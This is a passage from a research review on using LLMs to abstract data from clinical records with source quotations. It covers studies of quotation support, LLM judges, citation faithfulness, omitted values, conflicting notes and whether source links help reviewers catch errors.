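Quotations that appear in the source are often not enough to support the extracted value, even in short texts. In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) gave three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5) the titles and abstracts of 200 randomized cancer trials. The models had to label each trial as admitting patients with localized disease, metastatic disease or both, and could abstain if the abstract did not contain enough information. They returned only the label in one condition, and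 the label with a verbatim supporting quotation in the other. The team ran each condition three times per abstract.

A text search found valid quotations in 83.3% to 91.2% of runs, depending on the model. The models gave a usable label in only 84.3% to 94.5% of runs, so much of the shortfall probably comes from abstentions rather than misquotation. A separate LLM then judged whether each quotation supported its label, and accepted only 48.0% to 78.8% of the predictions that came with evidence.

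The labels may explain part of that gap. A phrase such as "patients with metastatic prostate cancer" shows that a trial admitted people with metastatic disease, but not that it excluded everyone else.

Requiring a quotation had small effects on the answers. The share of runs with a usable label fell from 86.2% to 84.3% for GPT-5.2, from 98.3% to 92.8% for Gemini and from 96.0% to 94.5% for Claude. Windisch and colleagues measured accuracy with macro-F1, which combines missed and false labels into one score and weights every category equally. Among the usable labels, macro-F1 rose slightly for GPT-5.2 and Gemini and fell for Claude. Accuracy improved when the researchers kept only the predictions whose quotations the judge had accepted, although this left fewer predictions. Checking whether a quotation supports a value can therefore help a team decide which values to accept automatically and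 which to send to a person.

Zhang and colleagues broke the path from answer to evidence into separate steps. They generated 222 questions from four US guidelines on cardiovascular prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Every model received the same guideline sections for a given question and had to answer in two or three sentences, with a short verbatim quotation after each clinical claim. Software then split the answers into sentences, and an LLM picked out those that made a checkable claim. Claude Opus 5 made 658 such claims:

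| Measure | Definition | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Citation coverage | Share of claims with a citation | 645 of 658 (98.0%) |
| Verbatim compliance | Share of citations whose quotation passes the verbatim check | 1,065 of 1,065 (100.0%) |
| Claim support, lenient | Share of claims with a valid quotation that the quotation supports at least in part | 643 of 645 (99.7%) |
| Claim support, strict | Share of claims with a valid quotation that the quotation supports in full | 244 of 645 (37.8%) |
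| Certified claim rate | Share of all claims with a valid quotation that supports them in full | 244 of 658 (37.1%) |

Claude Opus 5 had 13 claims fail certification because they lacked a citation, 2 because the quotation gave no support, and 399 because the quotation gave only partial support. None failed because of misquotation. Its certified claim rate was 37.1% in the main run and about 43% in two repeat runs, so the main-run figure is at the low end for this model. The best model in the main run, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3%.

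Partial support is most common because a sentence usually makes several points and a short quotation covers only some of them. In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to lower the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation supported the drug, dose and purpose, but not the starting time. Unsupported details like this accounted for 347 of the model's 401 shortfalls. In another 40, the claim was stronger than its source, as when a model turns "suspicious for metastasis" into "metastasis".

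Long sentences make the problem worse. The quotations fully supported 59.3% of Claude Opus 5's claims of under 25 words, but only 28.1% of those with 35 words or more. Length is not the only factor, because the quotations fully supported 72.1% of GPT-5.4's long claims.

Most of the missing evidence was in the text the model had already received. The researchers had an LLM search the same guideline sections for text that covered the unsupported part of each claim. It found such text for 316 of 345 claims, which raised the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. The higher figure may be too high, because the researchers counted a claim as recovered once the new text passed the verbatim check, without running the support judge again.

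The prompt's wording also affected the results. The original prompt asked for a "SHORT verbatim passage". When the team asked instead for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes", Claude Opus 5's certified claim rate rose to 54.0%, and quotations across all models became about 27% longer.

A data element is shorter than a sentence of medical advice, which should help, but its definition adds facts that the evidence must establish. For the invented patient, evidence for the date 14 March must show that a doctor took a sample that day, that the sample contained cancer, and that the cancer had spread from elsewhere. A prompt that lists these facts and asks for a span supporting each would suit this variable better than one that asks for "a supporting quote".

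Windisch et al. and Zhang et al. both used published texts rather than patient records. Abstracts and guidelines are edited, mostly written in full sentences, and contain little of the repetition and contradiction found in a chart. Zhang et al. also wrote each question from a particular guideline section so that the section would contain the answer, and they describe their setup as close to a best case.

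### A two-layer check on patient notes

Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *VERGE*, built a system for clinical notes that checks separately whether a cited passage exists and whether it supports the value. The notes came from Parkland Health, a safety-net health system in Dallas, and concerned adults under 50. The system had to decide which of seven findings each note documented: six warning symptoms of colorectal cancer, such as rectal bleeding and abdominal pain, and a family history of the disease. A clinician labeled 4,033 pairs of note and finding, 702 of them positive.

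A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, first reads the whole note and returns a yes or no for each finding, with supporting text from the note. A second step puts these answers into a standard format without access to the note, so it cannot add evidence of its own. Each positive answer then goes through two layers of checks.

The first layer grades how closely the cited text matches the note. It checks for an exact match, then for a match after standardizing case, spacing and quotation marks, and then for at least four consecutive matching tokens. It also calculates three similarity scores, two based on shared words and one on embeddings. The checks and scores together produce a grade of strong, moderate, weak or none. An answer can pass with a moderate grade, so the cited text is not always verbatim.

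In the second layer, an LLM judge reads the full note to assess clinical validity. It checks whether the note asserts the finding, whether the finding applies to this patient and to the right time, and whether the cited text directly supports this specific finding. For family history, the text must also name a blood relative and the right type of cancer. The system checks negative answers differently.

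An answer that fails goes to a correction step, where the model rereads the note along with a list of the problems. If it still answers "yes", it must supply an exact or nearly exact quotation, or the system changes the answer to "no". If the label changes, the answer goes back through the checks; otherwise it leaves the loop. After five rounds without a resolution, the system flags the answer for a person to review.

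The CT quotation for the invented patient would get a strong grade in the first layer. The second layer should reject it, but only if the judge's instructions include the study's requirement for tissue confirmation.

The checks raised precision, the share of positive answers that were right, from 0.764 to 0.849 (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.057 to 0.112). Recall, the share of true findings that the system found, went from 0.705 to 0.702, a difference well within chance. False positives fell from about 153 to about 88. The system changed 133 labels, 98 from wrong to right and 35 from right to wrong.

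The first check sent 367 of the 4,033 answers (9.1%) for correction, which changed the label in 80 cases and kept it in 226. The remaining 61, or 1.5% of all answers, went to a person because the label kept changing or the correction step failed. That is little work for reviewers, but it misses most of the errors. The reported precision and recall imply about 88 false positives and 209 missed findings in the final labels. Even if all 61 flagged answers were wrong, more than 230 errors would have entered the dataset unflagged.

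The reasons for correction fit the pattern in the published texts. The judge found a problem of clinical validity in 222 of the 367 answers, while each kind of grounding problem (weak, missing or unmatched evidence) affected 46 or fewer. In one case, the model answered "yes" for abdominal pain but accurately quoted a sentence about bright red blood after a bowel movement, so a verbatim check would have passed the link.

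A rule-based program with no LLM had almost the same precision (0.846), but it found only 61.3% of the true findings. The same small model did the extraction, judging and correction, so a misreading at one stage could easily recur at the next. Replacing it with a model from another family, Ministral 3 14B, gave similar results (precision 0.861, recall 0.693). The labels came from a single clinician, so some apparent errors may be matters of opinion.

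### How far to trust an LLM as a judge of support

Apart from VERGE's final scores, the support figures above all come from LLM judges. The usual way to test a judge is to compare it with people and calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

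Zhang and colleagues had two of the paper's authors label 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. The annotators agreed with the judge on 91.4% and 88.6% of the claims (kappa 0.858 and 0.810), about as well as they agreed with each other (0.853). In most disagreements, the annotators were more lenient than the judge. Both accepted all 30 claims that the judge had rated fully supported, but one upgraded four of the 30 it had rated partially supported, and the other upgraded five. If the judge was equally strict with Claude Opus 5, that model's certified claim rate would be about 45% to 47% instead of 37.1%.

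*MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports similar agreement. Two physicians reviewed 300 cited claims that GPT-5.5 had judged, and their verdicts matched the model's in 91.3% of cases (kappa 0.82). They differed mainly on claims that required a small medical inference. For example, a source may advise against a drug when eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is below 30, and the claim may be that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no dose adjustment. Chart abstraction often requires such inferences. "Liver, core biopsy: adenocarcinoma" supports a diagnosis of metastasis only if the reader infers that the cancer began elsewhere.

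Results are weaker on other tasks. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 14,274 pairs of a claim and a biomedical article. The models had to decide whether the article supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. Large models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, averaged 71.7% to 73.6% accuracy. Ambiguous claims and faulty labels account for some of the errors. People also disagree about support. On a separate sample of 100 pairs, three annotators with biomedical training each matched the group's final consensus on only 73 to 78 pairs, and on 54 to 69 when they used a five-point scale.

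The choice of judge can also change the result. In Zhang and colleagues' main analysis, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 73.5% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's cited claims as fully supported, while Grok 4.3 rated 53.6% as fully supported using the same claims and quotations. A support rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the judge and gives its prompt.

A judge can show high agreement on a test sample and still be wrong in most of its warnings. Zhang and colleagues chose their 70 claims so that more than half had some problem, but problems may be rare in a good pipeline. Suppose 50 of 1,000 links are bad, and a judge catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. It will flag 45 bad links and 95 good ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings will be false.

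Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, found that an automated checker often rejected claims that were not errors. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, and GPT-4.1 mini checked each claim against passages from European cardiology guidelines. The researchers audited all 606 rejected claims, and only 44.7% to 50.6% were genuine errors, depending on how the system retrieved the passages. When GPT-5.4 repeated a sample of the checks, it agreed with GPT-4.1 mini on 74.2% of them (kappa 0.505). The checker's acceptances were more reliable. A physician who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts found five errors, which gives an estimated error rate of about 3.2% among all accepted claims after adjusting for the sampling method.

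False warnings do little harm if a person checks them. In the example of 1,000 links, a reviewer would read 140 passages instead of 1,000 and miss five bad ones. False warnings are riskier in an automatic correction loop, because the model may change something that was right. In Masimov and colleagues' system, 49 of the rejected claims left in the final answers were genuine errors, and the loop had introduced 17 of them. VERGE similarly turned 35 correct labels into wrong ones.

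A judge's verdict also depends on what the judge is given. Zhang and colleagues' judge received only the question, the claim and the quotations, so its verdict reflects whether a reader could confirm the claim from those words alone. VERGE's judge receives the whole note, which helps it detect a "denies" that comes before the quotation in the same sentence, but it may also accept a weak quotation because better evidence appears elsewhere. *VeriFact* (2025) takes an intermediate approach, giving the judge facts retrieved from the patient's record and allowing it to answer that they do not address the statement. Instructions can further narrow what the verdict covers. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the judge prompt for a system that checks AI-written clinical notes includes an instruction not to flag omissions.

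A team that wants to use a judge for chart abstraction should give it the variable's definition and test it on a sample of the team's own links, with enough bad links to measure both missed problems and false warnings. Agreement figures from guidelines are a poor substitute for this test.

### Whether the answer depended on the quotation

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguished a citation that supports an answer from one that the model used to produce it. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents retrieved by a search. Under their definition, a citation is faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. The invented CT link would meet the causal condition but not the support condition, so it is useful to assess the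 two separately.

Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalization when a model already has an answer and then finds a matching document. To test for this, they took a short phrase from a model's cited answer, added it to a document unrelated to that part of the answer, and asked the question again. A model that cites documents for their content should not cite the altered one. Command R+ cited it in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

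Those percentages need a baseline, because a model may cite the altered document for reasons unrelated to the added phrase. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared each result with a baseline without the phrase. For documents that the model had already cited for another sentence, the citation rate was 79% to 90% with the phrase and 100% without it. The raw rate therefore reflected only how the researchers had selected the documents, which casts doubt on the 55% in the original study. For relevant documents that the model had not cited, the phrase did cause the model to cite them, in 9.1% to 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

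In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about the actor. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

Copied text in health records may cause the same mistake, but neither study used clinical text. In the closest test on patient records, Palacios and colleagues hid cited values from their diabetes pipeline and measured how much its predicted risk changed. Hiding the ten most important citations changed it by 0.32 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.065 for ten randomly chosen values. The citations therefore influenced the predictions as a group, but removing any single one made little difference because many values supported the same prediction.

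Extraction differs because one sentence can be enough to establish a date. A team could test faithfulness by changing the biopsy date in a copy of the invented pathology report from 14 March to 21 March and running the pipeline again. If the answer changes to 21 March, it depended on the report. If it stays at 14 March with the same link, the model probably took the date from somewhere else, such as a later clinic note. Deleting the report would be less informative, because the model could then take the date from the clinic note even if it had used the report the first time.

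For a reviewer checking a single value, faithfulness matters less than support. If the pathology report establishes the date as 14 March, that date is well supported however the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters more when reviewers check only a sample of values and the team wants to draw conclusions about the rest. A model that copies dates from clinic notes and then links them to pathology reports will look reliable as long as the two agree. If a clinic note has a mistyped date, the model will return the wrong date, and reviewers could not have predicted this from the good links in their sample.

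## Errors that a cited passage does not reveal

After the review, the invented patient's date of 14 March has a genuine source link that supports it, but the date is still wrong because the January letter records an earlier biopsy. This case contradicts the third premise of the argument for source links, that a reader can see the errors that matter from the cited passage.

### Missed values

Suppose the study also records whether patients had chemotherapy before coming to the hospital, and only the January letter mentions it. The pipeline returns nothing for this variable, so the reviewer has no link to open. The blank would look the same if the patient had never had chemotherapy.

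A pipeline can miss text as well as images like the letter. In an audit of an LLM that extracted dementia scores from clinical notes, *Dementia-R1* (2026) attributes 4 of 11 errors to values outside the text the pipeline read. Fuchs and colleagues limited the problem of outside records by including only patients who were diagnosed and had their first course of treatment in one health system. This makes the test of the models cleaner, but a study that copies the rule excludes patients who moved between hospitals.

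Omissions seem to be much more common than fabrications. For *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a structured dataset built from hospital discharge summaries, reviewers validated 13,744 items and found 231 omissions and 14 fabrications. The gap is less consistent in AI-written summaries of patient records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites one evaluation in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations across 147 summaries, and another in which 47% of summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. A summary has to leave out most of the record, so reviewers can disagree about what it should have included. A missed data element is a clearer error because the researchers have already decided to collect that value.

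LLM judges are a weak safeguard against omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight judge designs on pairs of clinical notes, one complete and one with a known error. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the two apart when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact. Rewording the prompt helped little. Listing the facts in the consultation transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped more, but the better of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%.

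In chart abstraction, the data dictionary already lists what to look for, so a pipeline can run a second search for every variable it left blank. But if that search covers the same documents as the first, it will also miss the January letter.

### What checking every link measures

In a hypothetical study of 1,000 patients, 200 have metastatic cancer according to their full records. The pipeline returns "yes" with a source link for 170 patients.

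| | Metastasis in the full record | No metastasis in the full record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline returns "yes", with a link | 160 | 10 | 170 |
| Pipeline returns "no" or nothing | 40 | 790 | 830 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A reviewer who opens all 170 links and judges them perfectly will find 10 errors. The reviewer can report that 94% of the positive values were right before correction and that all of them are right afterward. But the dataset contains only 160 of the 200 true cases, a sensitivity of 80%. The reviewer would have opened the same 170 links and found the same 10 errors if the pipeline had missed 4 patients or 400 instead of 40.

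To estimate the number of missed cases, the team has to read the records of a sample of the other 830 patients. If 5 of 100 sampled patients turn out to have metastatic cancer, the best estimate is about 42 missed cases among the 830. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 to 94, which puts sensitivity between 63% and 92%. Even if a sample of 100 contained no missed cases, there could still be about 25 among the 830. A larger sample narrows the range. The team can also sample more heavily where missed cases are likely, such as among patients who received drugs for advanced cancer, and then weight the results to match the whole group.

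Readers need each patient's full record, including scans, and should not see the pipeline's answers. If they read only the documents sent to the model, they will miss anything the document filter removed. They should also read the full records of some patients for whom the pipeline reported a value, because a date can be correctly linked to its cited passage and still be wrong.

*CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a study protocol for AI-based detection of prostate cancer, includes a check in which two clinically trained annotators will independently review the charts of at least 200 randomly chosen patients. The team will then calculate precision and recall for each variable. With 200 patients, the recall figures will be imprecise for any finding that few of them have.

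### Negative answers

A pipeline may return "no history of cancer" for a patient and link to a 2021 clinic note that contains exactly those words. The note is fair evidence of what the patient told one clinician that day. But a surgeon's letter from 2016 about a melanoma, or a new cancer diagnosis in 2023, would make the extracted value wrong. A reviewer who reads only the linked sentence would miss either one.

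VERGE, Hooman and colleagues' system for finding symptoms of colorectal cancer in clinical notes, checks a "no" answer before accepting it. It searches the note for the finding's name, synonyms and abbreviations, then checks whether any matching text states that the patient has the finding now. It disregards denials, old or resolved entries in the problem list, and passing mentions. If affirmative text remains, VERGE sends the answer to the correction step.

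The search flagged 189 negative answers, about half of the answers VERGE sent for correction, but VERGE's overall recall did not improve. One likely reason is that the search uses the same vocabulary as the original extraction, so both can miss unusual wording. Hooman and colleagues also found that VERGE sometimes rejected a bad quotation and then answered "no" without looking for a good one.

The model's uncertainty was also tested as a way to find errors. Of 571 negative answers the model was unsure about, only 53 were wrong. A targeted review corrected 5 of those errors but created 35 new false positives. The uncertainty mostly reflected notes that were hard to interpret, so it could still help a team choose records for a person to read.

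VERGE also works on one note at a time, so its "no" means that the finding is not in that note. The median note in its test had only 383 tokens. A study of patients needs an answer that covers hundreds of notes, and each additional note adds a chance of missing the finding.

A record of the documents searched shows the scope of a negative answer. "No mention of cancer in 41 reports from 2021 to 2024" is a weaker statement than "no history of cancer", and a reader can see that it does not cover 2016. If the model was given only retrieved passages, the record should list them, because a search of 41 reports may return only a few paragraphs. The record still cannot show whether the model overlooked a sentence in the text it was given.

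Retrieval can still help with negative answers. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found that models were better at recognizing that information was absent when they received retrieved passages, and better at reasoning over time when they received the full notes. A pipeline may therefore need different methods for "any history of cancer" and "date of first recurrence".

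Many teams also allow the value "not documented", so that the dataset can separate a note that denies a finding from a note that is silent about it. Models apply this distinction inconsistently. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, ran three differently worded prompts on the same hospital discharge summaries. Each prompt asked for 17 items, such as whether the patient had acute kidney injury, with the options "yes", "no" and "not documented". Across 6,500 summaries, GPT-5.4 nano's answers to the three prompts disagreed 24,523 times:

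| Type of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| "No" and "not documented" | 68.6% |
| "Yes" and "not documented" | 29.4% |
| "Yes" and "no" | 1.9% |

A larger model, GPT-5.4, was no more consistent overall. On the 1,500 summaries both models processed, the median kappa between prompts was 0.68 for the larger model and 0.69 for the smaller one. When Murin merged "no" with "not documented", kappa rose to 0.91 for the larger model and 0.81 for the smaller one. The larger model was therefore more consistent in identifying whether a finding was present, but not in distinguishing an explicit "no" from "not documented".

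Murin had no human reference standard, so these figures measure consistency, not accuracy. They still suggest that a team should define "no" as carefully as "yes". For example, the definition should settle whether "no significant past medical history" counts as a denial of cancer. A team that does not need to distinguish a patient whose doctor ruled something out from one whose doctor never asked can merge the two values and avoid most of the disagreement.

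### Conflicting notes and tables

Another part of the record can also contradict a positive statement. Suppose a patient's intake form reads "never smoked", and a year later a lung specialist writes that the patient smoked a pack a day until 2015. A link to the form leads to a real quotation that supports "never smoker", but a reader who checks only the form will not see the specialist's note.

Conflicts also occur within a single note. Many notes contain a review of systems, a templated list of symptoms in which "denies" may be the default. A doctor can describe a patient's rectal bleeding in one paragraph and leave "denies rectal bleeding" in the list below. VERGE's prompt includes a rule, developed with a physician at the health system, to follow the narrative when it conflicts with the list.

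When Hooman and colleagues added the rule to a basic prompt, recall rose from 0.715 to 0.755, but precision fell from 0.706 to 0.625. This meant about 28 more true findings and about 110 more false positives. Further changes to the prompt raised precision above its original level, but left recall slightly below where it started. The rule is sensible, and a human abstractor would probably follow something like it, but it also seems to make a small model more likely to output "yes" when the list was right.

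Notes can also disagree with the record's coded tables. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared 105 hospital notes with the same patients' tables, which included laboratory results, prescriptions and vital signs. The tables did not support 2,195 of the 8,042 items checked (27%). The share was 42% in discharge summaries, 17% in nursing notes and 16% in physician notes. An item counted as inconsistent whenever the tables failed to support it, and either the note or the tables could be wrong or incomplete, so these percentages are not error rates.

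The team also built EHR-Inspector to find such disagreements automatically. It splits a note into segments, works out the dates behind phrases such as "postoperative day 3", and picks out the items that should have a counterpart in the tables. It then excludes past history and future plans, and an LLM searches the tables for evidence on the remaining items. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the four models tested, the system found and correctly classified 73% to 80% of the annotators' items, depending on note type, and about 72% of the items it identified were right. Those figures allow for clinically reasonable differences from the annotators' labels. Under strict scoring, they were 65% to 73% and 63% to 66%, respectively.

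The most common error for every model was stopping the search too early. EHR-Inspector could still provide useful warnings, especially about drugs and laboratory values. It would be less useful for the date of metastatic diagnosis, which often has no counterpart in the tables. After any warning, someone would still have to decide which source to believe.

Showing the reviewer several passages helps only if the pipeline has found them. If it found only the patient's intake form, the reviewer will see one link, even if the display can hold ten.

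### Values inferred from several notes

For some variables, no single sentence contains the answer. Suppose a study records why patients stopped taking oxaliplatin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage nerves. On 2 May a nurse writes that a patient has numb feet, on 9 May the drug is missing from the medication list, and on 20 May the oncologist writes "tolerating treatment better now". The pipeline infers that the patient stopped the drug because of nerve damage.

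A link to the nurse's note supports only the numbness. Links to all three notes make the inference reasonable, so a pipeline that returns such a value should attach all three and explain how they connect. But an April treatment plan that scheduled the last dose for early May would suggest a different reason, and none of the three notes mentions that plan. A reviewer judging an inference also needs the evidence against it, which a pipeline will not provide if it searches only for support.

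Models are also less accurate at this kind of work. In *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a set of clinical questions about long obstetric and gynecological records, accuracy fell as records grew longer and questions required more complex evidence. An agent that first identified the decision to be made and then searched the record for relevant facts performed best. A similar agent for chart abstraction could look for the treatment plan before choosing a reason for stopping treatment, if instructed to consider whether the stop was planned.

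### Errors in the record itself

The cited note may be wrong. Suppose a doctor writes "taking tamoxifen" in January, the patient stops the drug in March, and the doctor copies the old text into new notes in April, June and September. A pipeline that looks for current medication in the latest note will return tamoxifen and link to a clear sentence from September. The link will pass every test of whether the cited sentence exists and supports the extracted value.

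In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of clinicians' views on copying text between notes, all respondents said the practice can increase errors, and respondents admitted forgetting to update copied text. *MEDEC* (2024) cites a US survey in which one in five patients who had read a clinical note reported a mistake, and 40% of those who reported one considered it serious. The most common mistakes concerned current or past diagnoses, which are among the variables researchers most often want.

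AI-written notes could add errors to the record. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, took real hospital records and had an LLM insert a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in them, worded as a possibility. Other models then summarized each record. The main model repeated the inserted diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when that diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main condition, and in 16.1% when it does not. It almost always still described the diagnosis as a possibility, and standard quality scores for the summaries did not reveal the error.

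The test concerned summaries, not data extraction, and the errors were artificial, so it cannot show how often this happens in practice. A clinician who reviewed 24 of the insertions judged only 14 to be unsupported by the record. But a pipeline that read such a note could still quote a real sentence from it, and a reviewer who opened the link would have no reason to doubt that sentence.

Evidence outside the cited passage can reveal some of these errors. Software can detect repeated text and show when a sentence first appeared, so the reviewer would see that the September statement about tamoxifen dates from January. Pharmacy records could show that the refills stopped in March. When a mistake appears only once and nothing contradicts it, neither a pipeline nor a human abstractor can detect it from the record.

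### What clinicians know about their notes

Experienced abstractors deal with many of these problems by knowing which notes to trust. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026), in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, studied whether clinicians could pass that knowledge on to a model. Over eight months, they worked with nine researchers from seven cancer research teams to build and use a tool called Libretto. A user describes what to extract, an LLM (GPT-5 mini) searches the patients' notes, and the tool highlights the source of each answer. Libretto runs on LangExtract, the open-source library that finds the character positions of quoted text.

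The teams attempted fourteen abstraction tasks and met barriers in twelve. The two exceptions were listing patients' signs of neurofibromatosis, a genetic condition that causes tumors, and identifying why patients had not received a colonoscopy. Sivaraman and colleagues saw no hallucinations in any project. The participants liked being able to jump from an answer to its source, and most of their difficulties were unrelated to tracing answers to sources.

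The clinicians had firm views on which sources to trust. One took the date of diagnosis from the pathology specimen or the surgery, never from a clinic note. After the model returned conflicting cancer stages from two sections of the same pathology report, another trusted the diagnostic section over the clinical history. Some said that the latest note often contains everything a researcher needs, unless it repeats an error copied from an earlier note. Notes often omit how well a patient was functioning, so one clinician taught students to judge this from mentions of walking aids or a nursing home.

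Little of this made it into the model's instructions. At first, users could choose notes only by writing a database query. Most of the clinicians could not edit the queries, and even the technical staff struggled to express "reliable for this purpose" in terms of note types and departments. Excluding the less reliable notes was also a poor solution, because the model often needed them for context. Telling the model to use only the diagnostic section worked imperfectly, since not every report has one.

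LangExtract reads notes in chunks and treats each result as independent, so the model could not weigh a scan against a later biopsy or work out when a cancer had first returned. It also sometimes gave a negative answer for a chunk that contained nothing relevant. One early attempt to extract tumor details produced more than 300 results for a single patient, most of them redundant.

Clinicians also found the instructions hard to change. Each task had a prompt, a description of the output fields and a set of worked examples, and the same instruction could appear in all three. One researcher edited the prompt and found that the other two parts had not changed. Most participants let an LLM write the whole specification, skimmed it, and asked the LLM for another version when the results were wrong. They had little control over rules they could easily have explained to a student.

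They also misjudged which tasks would be easy. One expected cancer stage to be simple to extract, because "I know where to look", and the reasons behind treatment decisions to be hard. The model did well with the reasons, which it could give in free text. All three attempts to extract cancer stage had problems, because definitions of stage vary between specialists and a patient's stage can change over time.

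Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure accuracy against a reference standard, so the twelve barriers cannot be counted as twelve inaccurate datasets. A pipeline that can compare notes would remove some of the barriers, including the one caused by processing chunks independently. It would still need rules for which source to trust. A team can code the simpler rules, as Dickerson and colleagues did by having their pipeline look for diagnosis dates in pathology reports first. One Libretto participant doubted that any automatic rule would be enough for conflicts that depend on the individual case, "because a human would always have to double check".

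## Whether source links help clinicians catch errors

The fourth premise is that reviewers look at the linked passage and judge it correctly. Correcting the invented patient's date of 3 March takes four steps. The reviewer has to open the link to the CT report, read enough of it to notice "suspicious for", recognize that a suspicious scan is not tissue confirmation, and find the pathology report and enter 14 March. Because each step depends on the one before, a reviewer who succeeds nine times out of ten at each step will correct only about two-thirds of such errors.

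Researchers have mostly measured one or two of these steps, or only the accuracy of the finished data.

### Accuracy and speed of the finished data

The closest evidence comes from a user study of xllm, the pipeline that extracts values for an inflammatory bowel disease database and returns a quotation with each one. Neuse and colleagues had two residents, one fellow and one medical student each abstract 10 patients by hand and another 10 by reviewing and correcting the pipeline's values, with the source note one click away. The team then compared the entries with a reference standard made by an experienced clinician.

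Accuracy was 68% by hand (142 of 207 values) and 89% with the pipeline (185 of 207). The median time per patient was 9.4 minutes by hand and 3.6 minutes with the pipeline. Only the final entry counted, so these results reflect all four steps together.

It is much harder to tell how many errors the reviewers caught. The team also scored the model, MedGemma 3, on its own and reported an average accuracy of 69.3% over 12 variables. That average counts three variables as zero because the model extracted nothing for them. On the other nine, its accuracy averaged 92.3%. In the user study, people were right about two-thirds of the time alone and 89% of the time with the model. But that study covered a different set of variables and left out the rare ones, so the 89% is not directly comparable with either of the model's averages. The reviewers may have corrected many values, or they may mostly have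 accepted values that were already right.

The paper's text lists disease behavior, disease location and family history of cancer as the three variables the model missed, but its results table has a score for disease behavior and a blank for personal history of cancer. Either way, reviewers had no link to help them catch these failures. The model rarely invented values, returning one where the reference standard had none in 13 of 1,063 possible cases (1.2%).

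The timings suggest the checks were brief. The median time for the date of diagnosis was 65 seconds by hand and 13 seconds with the pipeline. For earlier dysplasia (precancerous changes) in the colon, it was 28 seconds by hand and 8 seconds with the pipeline. A reviewer can open a note and read a highlighted sentence in 13 seconds, but can't read all of a typical 250-word note. The interface logged what reviewers did, but the paper reports only the times, so it is unclear whether they opened every note.

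Neuse and colleagues think people working by hand lost accuracy because they had to search so many notes, and either stopped at the first plausible value or overlooked the right one. The pipeline shows reviewers a candidate value. If this explains the gain, a plain list of the model's values might have produced much of it. No group saw the model's values without links, so this remains untested.

Other weaknesses make the size of the gain uncertain:

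- Only four people took part, and the team excluded patients with the most and the least documentation, so nobody had to review the longest charts.
- One clinician made the reference standard. When two annotators independently agreed on a value, the reference standard matched them 81% of the time according to the methods section, but "in every case" according to the discussion.
- The paper gives two 95% confidence intervals for the same difference in accuracy, 10.2 to 31.6 percentage points in the text and 7.5 to 31.5 in a figure caption. The difference itself appears as 21.3 points, although the counts give 20.8.

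Both intervals exclude zero, and the gain is large enough that it is probably real. The gain is evidence for using xllm instead of working by hand, but it does not isolate the links' contribution.

*OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares manual and model extraction of 16 variables from the charts of 91 eye surgery patients at Columbia University. Accuracy was 83% for a clinician working by hand and 94% for the model before anyone reviewed its output. A clinician also reviewed the model's output with source excerpts, but nobody reviewed it without them, so this study cannot isolate the effect of links either.

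The best-controlled trial of a linked tool is from Duke University. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout, which searches a patient's whole record and attaches a citation to each claim in its answer. Twenty clinical staff from seven specialties each completed 10 cases, such as preparing a patient's history for a meeting of cancer specialists. They did five cases with Scout and five with the ordinary record system, in random order. Senior physicians scored the finished work without knowing which method was used.

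Cases took an average of 9.67 minutes with the record system and 6.03 minutes with Scout, a reduction of 37.6%. On a 10-point scale, work done with Scout scored 0.20 points higher for accuracy (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.61) and 0.84 points higher for completeness (0.44 to 1.24). Accuracy met the trial's standard for being no worse than ordinary work.

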